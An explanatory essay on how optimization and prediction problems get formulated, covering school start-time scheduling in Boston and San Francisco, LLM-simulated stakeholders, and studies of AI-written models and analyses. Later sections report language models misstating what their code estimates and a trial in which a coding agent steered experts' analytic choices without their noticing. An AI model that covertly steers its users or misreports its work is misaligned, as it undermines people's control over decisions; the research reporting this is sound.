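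In its survey, the district asked parents about particular start times as well as values. But it asked how they felt about each time for their own child, without mentioning how that time would burden anyone else. It also did not ask how they would feel about switching to it from their current time. A parent could give 7:15 a low score without revealing that a move from 9:30 to 7:15 would make them lose their job.

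The district also drew too strong a conclusion from the answers. To show that it was impossible to please everyone, its presentation used a school where 76 parents had answered and each start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. That would be true of 7:00 even if one parent liked it and the other 75 hated it. Parents who disagree about the best time may also still agree about the worst.

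Families who saw a draft schedule in the summer might have protested just as loudly, but their protests would have been useful because the district could have changed the weights and produced another draft. By December, only nine months remained before the new times took effect, and families had reason to treat the draft as a decision.

### Would any redistribution have failed?

Some of the people involved think the plan would have met resistance no matter how the district prepared it. Good start times are scarce, so giving them to some families means taking them from others. According to K-12 Dive, Bertsimas said parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children. K-12 Dive also reported opposition to new start times in other communities. Ito adds that families who liked the new schedule probably paid less attention to it.

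Some evidence supports this view. The researchers showed Ito a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of whom were white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. They had also noticed that most critics at the School Committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city.

A photograph of one protest is a poor sample of a city, though, and people with inflexible jobs are less likely to appear in it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why groups that represented the intended beneficiaries opposed the plan. Not all the critics were defending a popular time, either. The Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan* describes a first-grade teacher objecting that the school would move from 7:30, which most of its staff and parents wanted to keep, to 9:30. Pupils would then leave at 4:00, the limit the district was trying to enforce.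 A weighted sum permits this, because a large enough gain at other schools outweighs a loss at one.

Redistribution probably explains part of the protest, but the size of the changes explains more of the complaints, including those from people who were supposed to gain. The consultation explains why the district learned this so late.

Nobody ran the experiment that would properly distinguish these explanations. The researchers could have produced a schedule that moved good start times to poorer families in smaller steps over several years. If the same families had opposed it just as strongly, redistribution would look like the main cause. Goodman thinks a version that gave more weight to stability might have won more support while being somewhat less equitable.

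### A tool for exploring schedules in San Francisco

San Francisco's school district contacted Delarue in December 2020. A California law was about to require middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and some of the city's schools started earlier than that. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) describe how they approached the problem this time in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

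The researchers saw that they could compute a schedule but did not know enough about the objectives, while the officials who understood the objectives could not compute one. Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma in an earlier abstract of the study. In Boston, the researchers had to run the model whenever the district wanted to see the effect of a new priority, but in San Francisco they built a tool that officials could run themselves.

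The method has three parts:

1. A fast algorithm finds a good schedule for any given set of objectives. The researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs than in Boston, which cut the time for a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds.
2. The algorithm produces a large and varied collection of schedules that are all close to the best on cost. This reduced more than a septillion possibilities to a few thousand.
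3. Officials explore the collection in a spreadsheet. They tick boxes to impose constraints, such as a particular time for a particular school, and look at the best schedules that remain.

In an hour-long meeting, officials could look at two schedules at Boston's speed, or 120 at 30 seconds each. UVA Darden quotes Delarue as saying that the team wanted solutions that were "good enough" rather than the best. This makes sense when officials have not yet decided how much disruption to accept, because they gain little from saving one more bus under weights they may still change.

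Delarue and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how researchers and policymakers work together. In the model, when each side has to wait for the other, reducing that dependence helps more than making either side faster. *Optimization meets participation* describes a similar framework for drawing school zones. It alternates between generating maps and asking stakeholders to update their goals and constraints.

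San Francisco chose its schedule by April 2021. All 133 schools received new hours for the next school year, starting at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. The schedule also gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same end time so that their teachers could train together, which was not one of Boston's main goals.

### What the families thought

The researchers surveyed parents and staff in 2022. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority of whom approved of the changes.

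The families' answers are less flattering on closer inspection. Patel's *Surprise?* analyses 6,304 responses, so the larger figure probably includes many people who received the survey and never answered it. On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, slightly above neutral, with averages of 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families. Adjusting for groups that were less likely to respond barely changed the overall average.

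Satisfaction depended heavily on whether a family got the time it wanted:

| Start time the family received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

San Francisco therefore had disappointed families too, as anyone who blames redistribution for Boston's failure would expect. But the plan still went ahead, so the existence of losers is not enough to explain Boston's failure. The number of schools affected is not enough either, because San Francisco changed all of them.

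San Francisco and Boston differed in ways that make it hard to attribute the outcome to the spreadsheet. San Francisco had to comply with a state law, so some schools could not keep their old times. Its pupils were also learning from home when the district chose the schedule, and families had to rebuild their routines in the autumn anyway. Boston, by contrast, asked families to give up arrangements they were using.

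The evidence about families' opinions also differs between the two cities. San Francisco's survey came a year after the change, when people had adapted to it. Boston's families were reacting to a schedule they had never tried, and some might have come to like it.

It is also unclear how many ordinary families used San Francisco's tool. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says that principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators could all use such tools to explore schedules, but Delarue and colleagues write mainly about policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, San Francisco is better evidence for letting the people who set the objectives experiment with them than for showing drafts to the public.

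Drossman and colleagues also say that Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded, whereas in the earlier paper the researchers and Boston officials blamed the size of the changes. Sébastien Martin worked on both school projects, so the newer explanation comes from someone with a stake in the method meant to fix the problem.

### Simulating the conversation with language models

The San Francisco researchers spent months with the district, and few organisations can get that much help. Drossman and colleagues studied whether an AI system could do some of this work by talking to a decision maker, writing the optimization model, solving it and revising it in response to objections. They call such a system an optimization agent.

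Drossman and colleagues used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules. They had language models play the stakeholders because testing an agent with real principals and parents would have been slow and expensive, and other researchers could not have repeated the test with the same people.

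Each simulated stakeholder has a role, such as principal or transport coordinator, and a way of speaking. It also has a hidden utility function, a formula for how much it values any schedule. The underlying formula is equivalent to minimizing

αℓ + βc − γ,

where ℓ is the number of students at the busiest start time, c is the average change in minutes, and γ is the total value the stakeholder places on the times given to particular schools. A high ℓ means the district needs more buses. The weights α and β differ from one stakeholder to another.

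Suppose one schedule has 2,400 students at the busiest time and an average change of 20 minutes, and starts Everett Middle School at 8:40. Another has 2,000 students at the busiest time and an average change of 30 minutes, and starts Everett at 7:50. Everett's principal weights the number of students by α = 0.01 and the average change by β = 1, and values the 8:40 start at 15. Lower scores are better, so the principal prefers the first schedule, which scores 24 + 20 − 15 = 29, to the second, which scores 20 + 30 = 50. A transport coordinator with α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and no interest in Everett scores them at 130 and 115, and prefers the second.

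The stakeholder must not reveal these numbers. It sees its preferences as a table of values and can check how good a proposed schedule is, but it has to respond as a person would. For example, a parent might say "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family" without mentioning a weight. After the conversation, the researchers use the hidden formula to score the schedule the stakeholder chose.

In nearly 3,500 conversations where a stakeholder could react to an optimization agent's proposed schedules, the stakeholder ended up with its best possible schedule 65% of the time. When the same agent had only a single exchange, the figure was 17%, even though the stakeholder tried to share everything relevant at the start.

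### Four ways to build the agent

Drossman and colleagues compared four designs that gave the agent increasing amounts of help:

| Design | How the agent changes the model | Instructions about the school problem | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Writes Python code from scratch | None | Raw numbers |
| Prompted agent | Writes Julia code for the formulation | Yes, with a starting model | Raw numbers |
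| Prompted agent with readable results | Writes Julia code for the formulation | Yes, with a starting model | A readable schedule |
| Agent with tools | Calls four ready-made functions | Yes, with a starting model | A readable schedule |

The four functions fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight on an objective, put an upper limit on an objective, and remove an earlier constraint. The tailored designs reached better schedules in fewer exchanges than the general chatbot. This advantage held from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 but shrank as the models improved, so it may be even smaller with late-2026 models.

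General chatbots sometimes listed possible schedules instead of using a solver, and they used the conversation inefficiently. They also made silent modelling errors, in which the code runs and returns a schedule but does not represent what the person asked for. For example, a model can measure the change c at one school with two constraints:

c ≥ new time − old time

c ≥ old time − new time

Suppose an agent writes the first constraint, requires c to be at least zero, and forgets the second. The program then won't penalize moving a school earlier. It will still find an optimal schedule and report no error, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a parent finds that their child has to be at school two hours earlier.

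Ready-made functions prevent this because somebody has already checked the constraints, but they limit which problems the agent can formulate. For example, San Francisco wanted neighbouring elementary schools to finish at the same time. An agent with the four functions could force two schools into the same slot but could not tell the solver to keep them together in whichever slot works best. A user who raises something the designers did not expect may need the riskier agent that writes code.

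### Why simulated stakeholders may be too easy

Like the simulated users in the requirements interviews, these stakeholders start with a complete set of preferences. Drossman and colleagues varied how well the stakeholders understood themselves, but the table of values does not change during the conversation. In Boston, by contrast, some parents learned what they thought of a 7:15 school start only when the district proposed one.

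The formula also contains only three kinds of concern, and two of them, bus load and average change, are already in the starting model that the prompted agents receive. The third is about particular schools' times, which the agent can handle by fixing those times. These agents therefore mostly have to find the right weights and constraints. No stakeholder can bring up an unexpected concern, such as after-school jobs or a child on a different bus, so the experiment doesn't test whether conversation reveals an objective missing from the model.

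Each conversation also involves only one stakeholder. An agent that finds the principal's favourite schedule and then the coordinator's succeeds both times by this measure, but the district still has to choose between the two schedules.

These weaknesses may not cancel out completely in the comparison of 65% with 17%, even though the same simulated stakeholders took part in the single exchanges. A stakeholder that can check every proposal exactly gives reliable feedback, which helps the agent more in a long conversation than in a single exchange. A real parent may get tired, or accept the third schedule out of politeness. On the other hand, Drossman and colleagues expect structured interaction to help more in larger problems, in which case their ten-school test would understate the benefit.

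### Showing candidates for the support assistant

The broadband company can try this without an optimization agent. Instead of presenting only the plan with the highest count of solved problems, it could show people three ways to divide its monthly £10,000 between bill questions and broken lines:

| | Most problems solved | Split the budget | Repairs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill questions answered | 4,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
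| Lines repaired | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Problems solved | 4,040 | 2,600 | 200 |
| Customers with an unanswered bill question | 0 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Households without internet | 160 | 100 | 0 |

The company should show the plans to customers from the bottom two rows as well as to its directors, and tell each person what would happen to them. In Boston, that would have meant telling a family that its school's start time would move from 9:30 to 7:15, instead of giving it the district-wide percentages.

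Some reactions can be addressed by changing a weight in the objective. The finance director, for example, might move from the first plan to the second after seeing that the first leaves 160 households without internet. Other reactions will show that the plans describe the wrong choices. A customer who uses the line for a medical alarm could reject both plans because neither specifies whose lines the company will repair. Changing the weight on the number of repairs can't fix that, so the developers have to give the model a separate decision for each household, add the urgency of the repair to the objective, and show people a new set of plans.

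## When an AI system formulates the problem

Developers who rewrite a model after hearing from a customer with a medical alarm know they are formulating a problem, but many people now hand that work to a language model without noticing. Suppose a manager at the broadband company uploads last year's customer records and asks a coding agent to predict who will cancel, so that staff can phone those customers with an offer. The manager sees only a working program and a list of names, but to produce them the agent has to decide what counts as cancelling, over what period and for which customers, and what to do about the customers whom staff phoned last year.

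The last of these decisions is the easiest to miss. Last year's calls may have kept some customers who would otherwise have left, so the records suffer from decision dependence, which the manager's request doesn't mention.

### Whether models choose the right target

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models allow for decision dependence by asking 11 of them, from OpenAI and Anthropic, for code and an explanation in three settings. In child welfare, hotline workers need to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody investigates. In health care, the target is what a patient will cost without a place on a care-management programme. In employment, the target is what a jobseeker will earn without a training course.

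Each prompt included a description of the data and ten example rows, and each model answered every prompt 30 times. Another language model judged whether the code estimated the outcome without the intervention. For the newer models, its judgments matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 sampled responses.

Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses with the right target, for six older models tested in August 2026 and five newer ones tested in September:

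| What the prompt added | Older: child welfare | Older: health care | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: health care | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How the intervention affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, with a brief statement of the target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
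| The same, with a full definition of the target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| The target in mathematical notation and the ignorability assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Notation, assumption and instruction together | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the newer models, nearly all of the improvement comes from the second row, where the prompt explained in ordinary language, without statistics, that an investigation can change what happens to a child. With that explanation, the models almost always wrote suitable code. They could already apply the necessary method but usually did not without the explanation.

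That helps an analyst who already suspects the problem, but it helps the broadband manager much less, because knowing to mention last year's phone calls is the hard part of the formulation.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In child welfare without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30. The other three newer models did so in 3 of 90 responses combined.

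The models may not score as high on a company's own records as they did in employment. The employment data came from a job-training study that specialists in causal inference have analysed for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect the models had learned from that literature. The researchers had renamed the variables and slightly altered the numbers, but some responses still named the source.

The 2% figure for health care may look worse than it is, because only about 0.9% of the patients in those records were on the programme. Ignoring their treatment would change the average prediction very little, although it could matter for the sickest patients if most of the places went to them. Even a response that passed this test still predicted cost, which is a flawed proxy for need.

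### Explaining the difficulty and then ignoring it

When the newer models were given no guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses explained that past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes but included code that did not account for this. The figure was 40% in health care and 14% in employment.

In many of these responses, the explanation included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without the intervention. This warning appeared in 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases and all 21 employment cases, but only 25 of the 60 health care cases. One employment response accurately described its predictions as earnings "under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment".

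Responses like that one can be defended, since the code predicted the column named in the prompt and the text stated the limitation. But a busy manager may run the program, skim the text and miss the limitation. All 450 of the newer models' unguided responses included a way of making predictions, so even when a model identified two possible targets, it provided a method without first confirming which one the user needed.

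Partial guidance made misleading claims about the target more common among the older models. When the prompt described the setting, 8.1% of their responses contained such a claim, usually that the code estimated the target when it did not, compared with 3.8% without guidance. The description probably gave these models the right words to repeat. The newer models almost never made such claims.

When Zhang and Coston explicitly instructed the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all the code was correct, but only 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption behind the method. The caseworkers who chose which families to help might know that ignorability, one of those assumptions, is false, but no one is likely to ask them if the response doesn't mention it.

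Zhang and Coston studied only this formulation error and did not run the code. Their results provide little evidence of how models deal with a poor proxy or with a project that nobody should start.

### How a correct answer can hide a wrong model

Zhang and Coston could recognise a wrong formulation because they had already chosen the correct one. Users more often check whether the program runs and whether its answer looks sensible.

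*COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how little those checks can reveal. A factory wants to assign five workers to the five stations of an assembly line so that the line produces as much as possible. Each worker's speed varies from station to station. The line can go only as fast as its slowest station, but a language model wrote an objective that maximized the sum of the five speeds.

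With the speeds given in the problem, the mistake does no damage. The placement with the largest sum also has a slowest station of 5 pieces a minute, which is the best anyone can do. But suppose one worker, E, then gets better at station II, going from 7 pieces a minute to 10. The wrong objective now moves E there and sends worker C to station III, where C is slow:

| | Station I | Station II | Station III | Station IV | Station V | Sum of speeds | Output of the line |
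|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | D, 5 | C, 5 | E, 6 | B, 5 | A, 7 | 28 | 5 |
| After E improves at station II | D, 5 | E, 10 | C, 3 | B, 5 | A, 7 | 30 | 3 |

The line slows down because a worker got faster. A manager who approved the first placement would have had no reason to suspect the program.

Li, Xu and colleagues built a system that attaches a quotation from the request to every part of a formulation, so that people can check where each part came from. The faulty objective had the right quotation attached, about maximizing the line's overall capacity. When the system then rated its own work, it gave the objective 30 out of 100 because the objective added up the speeds. Quotations help a reviewer find the relevant sentence, but someone still has to check whether the formula matches its meaning.

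Faulty formulations reach the correct value often enough to undermine the usual test of these systems, which compares the final value with a known answer. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 6,292 formulations written by 13 models. For one model, 31.1% of the formulations that reached the correct optimal value contained an error.

One kind of error turns the constraint "exactly two" into "at most two". If a firm has to keep exactly two depots open, and two is also the cheapest number, both versions give the same plan. If rents rise until one depot is cheaper, the plan from the faulty version closes a depot the firm had to keep.

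The experts found errors in the variables of 1,126 formulations but in the objective of only 92. Test problems of this kind usually state the objective, so the low count doesn't show that an AI system would find the right one for someone who is unsure what to optimize. Li, Guo and colleagues also built a team of AI agents to look for errors in formulations. The team reported no errors in 85% of correct formulations, compared with 48% for a single agent. When the researchers planted one error in a formulation, the team's first diagnosis gave the right broad category 77% of the time. The team is therefore useful as a second check on a formulation, but not reliable enough to be the only one.

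Real requests are harder because the important facts often look like asides. In an example from *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a manager wants to schedule a line that can process 500 metres of packaging film a shift, and mentions at the end that quality inspectors can check only 200 metres a shift. A standard production schedule would plan for up to 1,500 metres over three shifts, but the inspectors could check only 600.

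### Whole projects for paying clients

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to professional practice. Its 31 tasks came from operations research projects in 10 industries, for which clients had paid a total of $3.68 million. An AI agent received the client's brief and data, and could question a simulated client at any point. The simulated client revealed at most three new facts about the business per question and gave no help with the modelling. A hidden program then checked the agent's solution against the client's rules and compared its value with that of the experts' solution, which the client had accepted.

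Eleven models attempted each task five times. The most reliable, Grok 4.6, satisfied every rule in 88% of attempts, and the least reliable, Hy3, in 45%. Solutions that satisfied every rule were about as good as the experts', with model averages between 97% and 101% of the experts' quality. Each model's average covers only the tasks where it satisfied the rules, so the averages do not show which model optimizes best. When Wang and colleagues scored unusable solutions as zero, Grok 4.6 reached 87% of the experts' level, and unusable solutions accounted for most of the shortfall.

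A solution can break a rule because the agent misunderstood the client, left something out, or made a mistake in the code. Wang and colleagues traced errors to eight possible origins, including the wrong decisions, constraints or objective, and found failures in both formulation and implementation. Earlier studies suggest that formulation causes more failures than implementation. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, incomplete or incorrect formulations caused 50% to 70% of failures in several of these studies. In one of the studies, about 95% of the generated programs ran.

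The benchmark scores agents against the experts' view of each problem, so an agent gets no credit for finding that the client commissioned the wrong project. The broadband company's directors would have accepted a well-built assistant that cut handling time, and an agent that matched that assistant would get full marks.

### Different conclusions from the same data

Asking several AI systems to analyse the same question may not be a reliable safeguard. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), cited by Zhang and Coston, reports that autonomous AI analysts given the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate reached different estimates and conclusions. Changing the underlying model, or the kind of analyst it was told to be, changed which conclusions were common, even among analyses that passed a check of their methods.

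A conclusion can therefore pass such a check without being the only reasonable one. A company that runs one analysis sees only one of these conclusions, not the ones other analyses would have reached. Someone who wants a particular answer could also keep changing the analyst's persona until the analyst gives that answer, and every version might pass review.

Disagreement between systems is at least visible. If all of an organisation's analysts use the same model with the same settings, they may agree because they all received the same advice.

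### Experts who follow the agent

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested whether experts still make the final decisions when they work with an AI system. Their randomised trial had 50 practitioners of causal inference, who each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

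The task included four analytical decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled |
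| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its option, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

These choices can change the problem as well as the calculation. Suppose 10 large farms produce 100 tonnes each and gain 1% from the advice, while 90 small farms produce 10 tonnes each and gain 5%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 4.6%, which clears the board's threshold. Weighted by production, it is 2.9%, which does not. The first figure measures the gain for a typical member, and the second measures the gain in the cooperative's total harvest. No calculation can determine which of these the board should care about.

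Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They did so 92% of the time when deciding what to measure, the decision closest to choosing an objective. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

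The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an analysis the researchers had not planned, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence the outcome substantially through the earlier steps, even if participants resisted its view on the last step.

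Most participants later remembered their decisions accurately, and just over half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned it.

### What this means for human review

Following the agent was not obviously a mistake, because both options were defensible and a participant with no strong view lost little by taking the advice. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. It also reports median times of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without. A company that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence would probably get slower and worse analyses.

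A reviewer who checks the finished report for errors will find none in the choice of weights, because neither choice is an error. The stated reasons look like the analyst's own, and a signature suggests that a person weighed the alternatives. But in 39% of the decisions, participants had neither taken a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

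Timing probably contributed, since the agent gave its view before the participant had taken one in 77% of the decisions. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which a first suggestion tends to pull later judgments towards it. Many participants may not have had an opinion for the agent to change.

The experiment exaggerates the bias found in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agent to favour a side. But even with no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred companies used it, they could reach a consensus that no one had argued for, whereas the coin flips in the experiment pushed people in different directions.

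The trial has other limits. It used a single task with invented data, and the researchers registered their plan after 17 of the 50 participants had started. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the field, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. A farm economist might have resisted the agent's choice of outcome measure more firmly, though many people who commission analyses from an agent know less than these participants did.

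### Questioning the request

An agent could also help by questioning what it has been asked to do. This matters most in what programmers call an XY problem, where someone wants to achieve X, decides that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. A common example is asking how to get the last three characters of a file name. The person usually wants the file's extension, so a helper who answers the literal question solves the wrong problem, and the answer fails for a name like "photo.jpeg".

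The broadband directors were losing customers, but they asked for shorter contacts. This is an XY problem, in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution (Y) instead of the underlying problem (X). An agent that knew only about the request could have built exactly what they asked for without addressing the loss of customers.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should consider the goal behind a request and interpret it neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user asks it to fix one bug, it should point out others it notices but need not fix them. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

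OpenAI's Model Spec similarly directs models to consider the intent behind an instruction. Its first version, from May 2024, told models to ask a clarifying question when a user's request in a live conversation was very unclear, but by default not to ask when their output went straight to another program.

Looking for ambiguity is a poor way to catch XY problems, because the requests are often clear. "Get the last three characters" has one meaning, and so did Zhang and Coston's prompt to predict the column for re-referral. The part of Anthropic's rules that covers goals fits these cases better. But applying it takes harder judgment, because the model has to identify clear requests that may not serve their purpose without treating every user as confused.

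Models have also been poor at detecting when they lack information. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from descriptions of software faults and let coding agents question a simulated user. The agents had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and tended not to ask questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When they did ask, they fixed considerably more faults. Those agents are now old, but the newer models in Zhang and Coston's study also went ahead without an answer.

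### The cost of asking too often

An agent that questions everything would be tiring to use. Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer, and a wrong assumption wastes an hour. Asking is worthwhile if the assumption has more than a one in 60 chance of being wrong. If an agent makes 20 assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, asking about all of them takes 20 minutes and saves 12 on average. The agent would do better to list its assumptions and let the user correct any that are wrong.

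This calculation depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. An agent that hasn't thought of decision dependence will put that chance near zero and never ask. The loss has to include harm to other people, such as a child whom the hotline ignores, as well as the user's wasted time.

Training can make models better at this trade-off. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose replies based on how well the whole conversation was likely to go, rather than on each reply alone. In a study with 201 people, users were more satisfied with this model and spent about 10% less time than with the comparison models. Questions don't necessarily make a task longer if they prevent rework.

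Questions are also useful after the work has begun. In the projects that Wang and colleagues studied, agents kept asking the client for facts while building and checking their solutions. A higher share of confirmed problems was resolved in some of these later stages than in earlier ones. If an agent finds that no schedule satisfies all the rules, it can ask the client a question about a specific conflict, which is easier to answer than a general request for more detail.

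The form of the question also matters, because people may not be able to describe what they want. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made a series of choices between lotteries and also wrote a prompt explaining their preferences to an AI agent that would choose for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through the choices, a quarter conveyed them better through the prompt, and the method made no difference for the rest. The broadband company's agent might learn more by asking the manager to choose between two lists of customers to phone than by asking for a definition of risk.

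Declining is sometimes the right response. Two of the older models refused 44 of Zhang and Coston's child-welfare requests, with nearly all of the refusals coming from GPT-5 Sol. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to take the concerns behind such refusals seriously but not to depend on a model to raise them. If one model declines to build something the company would be wrong to build, another will probably build it without comment.

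### A checklist for reviewing an AI formulation

The checks below combine the guidelines in Zhang and Coston with the advice from the study of experts. Nobody has yet tested whether the checks improve real projects. The first three come before the agent starts work.

1. Write down the decision that the analysis will inform, and which option you lean towards on any choice you can foresee. The agent's view will then not be the first one you consider.
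2. Put the purpose in the prompt, along with how past decisions may have changed the records. The broadband manager could write: "We want to know who would cancel if we did not phone them, and we phoned some of these customers last year."
3. Tell the agent to list every choice with more than one defensible answer, and to give the best case for each option before it recommends one.
4. Read the code as well as the explanation. Find the column it predicts, the information it uses, the records it trains on, any weights, and how it makes the final predictions. For an optimization model, match each rule in the request to a line in the model, and look for lines that match nothing.
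5. Change the data in a way that has an obvious right answer. If one worker gets faster and the line slows down, the objective is wrong.
6. Ask which assumptions the result depends on, and take each one to someone who could know whether it is false. The staff who chose whom to phone last year can say whether they avoided customers who had already made up their minds.
7. Rerun the analysis with the other option for each important choice. If the recommendation changes, show both versions to the people responsible for the decision, and let them choose on the basis of what they want to achieve.
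8. Record which options the agent proposed, which ones a person examined, and who made the choice. If the person who signs cannot explain why a competent colleague might have chosen differently, send the analysis back.

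## Recognizing a wrong problem after deployment

A formulation that passes every check before launch still depends on guesses about how people will respond to the system. After launch, the team can compare those guesses with what happens. But disappointing results look much the same whether the team solved the wrong problem or the right one badly. Most developers will suspect the model first, because improving models is their job.

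Four signs suggest that the question may be at fault. All of them also have more ordinary explanations:

| Sign | At the broadband company | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The metric improves while complaints rise | Contacts get shorter, but more customers complain about their bills | The company has more customers |
| Staff work around the system | Agents give customers a direct number so they can skip the assistant | The assistant is slow or often offline |
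| Fixes to the model do not help | A more accurate version leaves cancellations unchanged | The fix needs another billing cycle to work |
| Affected groups dispute the goal | Customers want a readable bill, not a quicker reply | The objectors would lose under any goal |

The most useful check is whether the system's successes lead to the result the company wants. Suppose 2% of customers later cancel when their contact met the target for handling time, compared with 20% when it missed. The company should then probably work on the contacts that missed. If 8% cancel in both groups, meeting the target makes no difference to cancellations, so a model that meets it more often won't reduce them. Difficult problems take longer to handle, so the company should compare contacts about the same kind of problem.

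Next, the company should check whether the successes achieved the stated objective. If they did, the company chose the wrong problem, and if not, the proxy is wrong.

### How much to reopen

Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished two ways of responding to an error. In single-loop learning, people change what they do but keep the goal and the assumptions behind it. In double-loop learning, they also question the goal and assumptions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees makes a single-loop correction when it turns on the heating in a colder room. Someone who asks whether an empty room needs to be at 20 degrees is beginning double-loop learning.

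Retraining the assistant to give shorter replies is single-loop learning, while asking why the company wants short contacts is double-loop learning. Single-loop learning is often enough because many faults are in execution.

In Ackoff's terms, people resolve a problem when they settle for something good enough, solve it when they find the best option within the existing formulation, and dissolve it when they change the situation so that the problem no longer arises. The broadband company could resolve its queue by hiring temporary agents, solve it by calculating the best mix of agents and AI, or dissolve it by sending bills that people can read. To dissolve it, the company has to change something the original formulation held fixed.

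Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* adapts these terms to the correction of errors and includes "unsolving", which means abandoning a solution based on the wrong formulation and structuring the problem again. This is harder after deployment because people may already depend on the solution.

### San Francisco's school assignments

Before San Francisco's school district chose its new start times, its Board of Education had given up on a different algorithm, which matched children to schools. From 2011, families could rank any schools in the city, and the algorithm assigned children using those rankings. When an elementary school had too few places, siblings of current pupils had priority, followed by children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores.

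The district's first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation. In December 2018, the board found that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced, and voted to design a new system. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, examined what had gone wrong. They interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

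The algorithm satisfied the preferences of underserved families very well. Among children who had priority because of where they lived, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But families' preferences were segregated by race and income, and an algorithm that satisfies such preferences reproduces the segregation.

School choice can make segregation worse. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, each with a school for 100 children. The north has 70 children from group A and 30 from group B, and the south has the reverse. If everyone attends the nearest school, each school is split 70 to 30. Now suppose families can choose, and 80 of the 100 group A families rank the north school first while 80 of the 100 group B families rank the south school first. Every child can have their first choice, and each school is split 80 to 20. In San Francisco, many schools had become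 more segregated than their neighbourhoods.

The system could therefore have satisfied families' preferences perfectly without addressing the district's main concern, so it was solving the wrong problem. Its proxies were also faulty. A family's ranked list was meant to show what the family wanted, but it also reflected what the family could manage. One parent without a car said a suggested school was three blocks uphill, too far to take a kindergartner with special needs in the rain. The district also used a child's address as a proxy for disadvantage, but only 53% of Black applicants lived in the priority areas.

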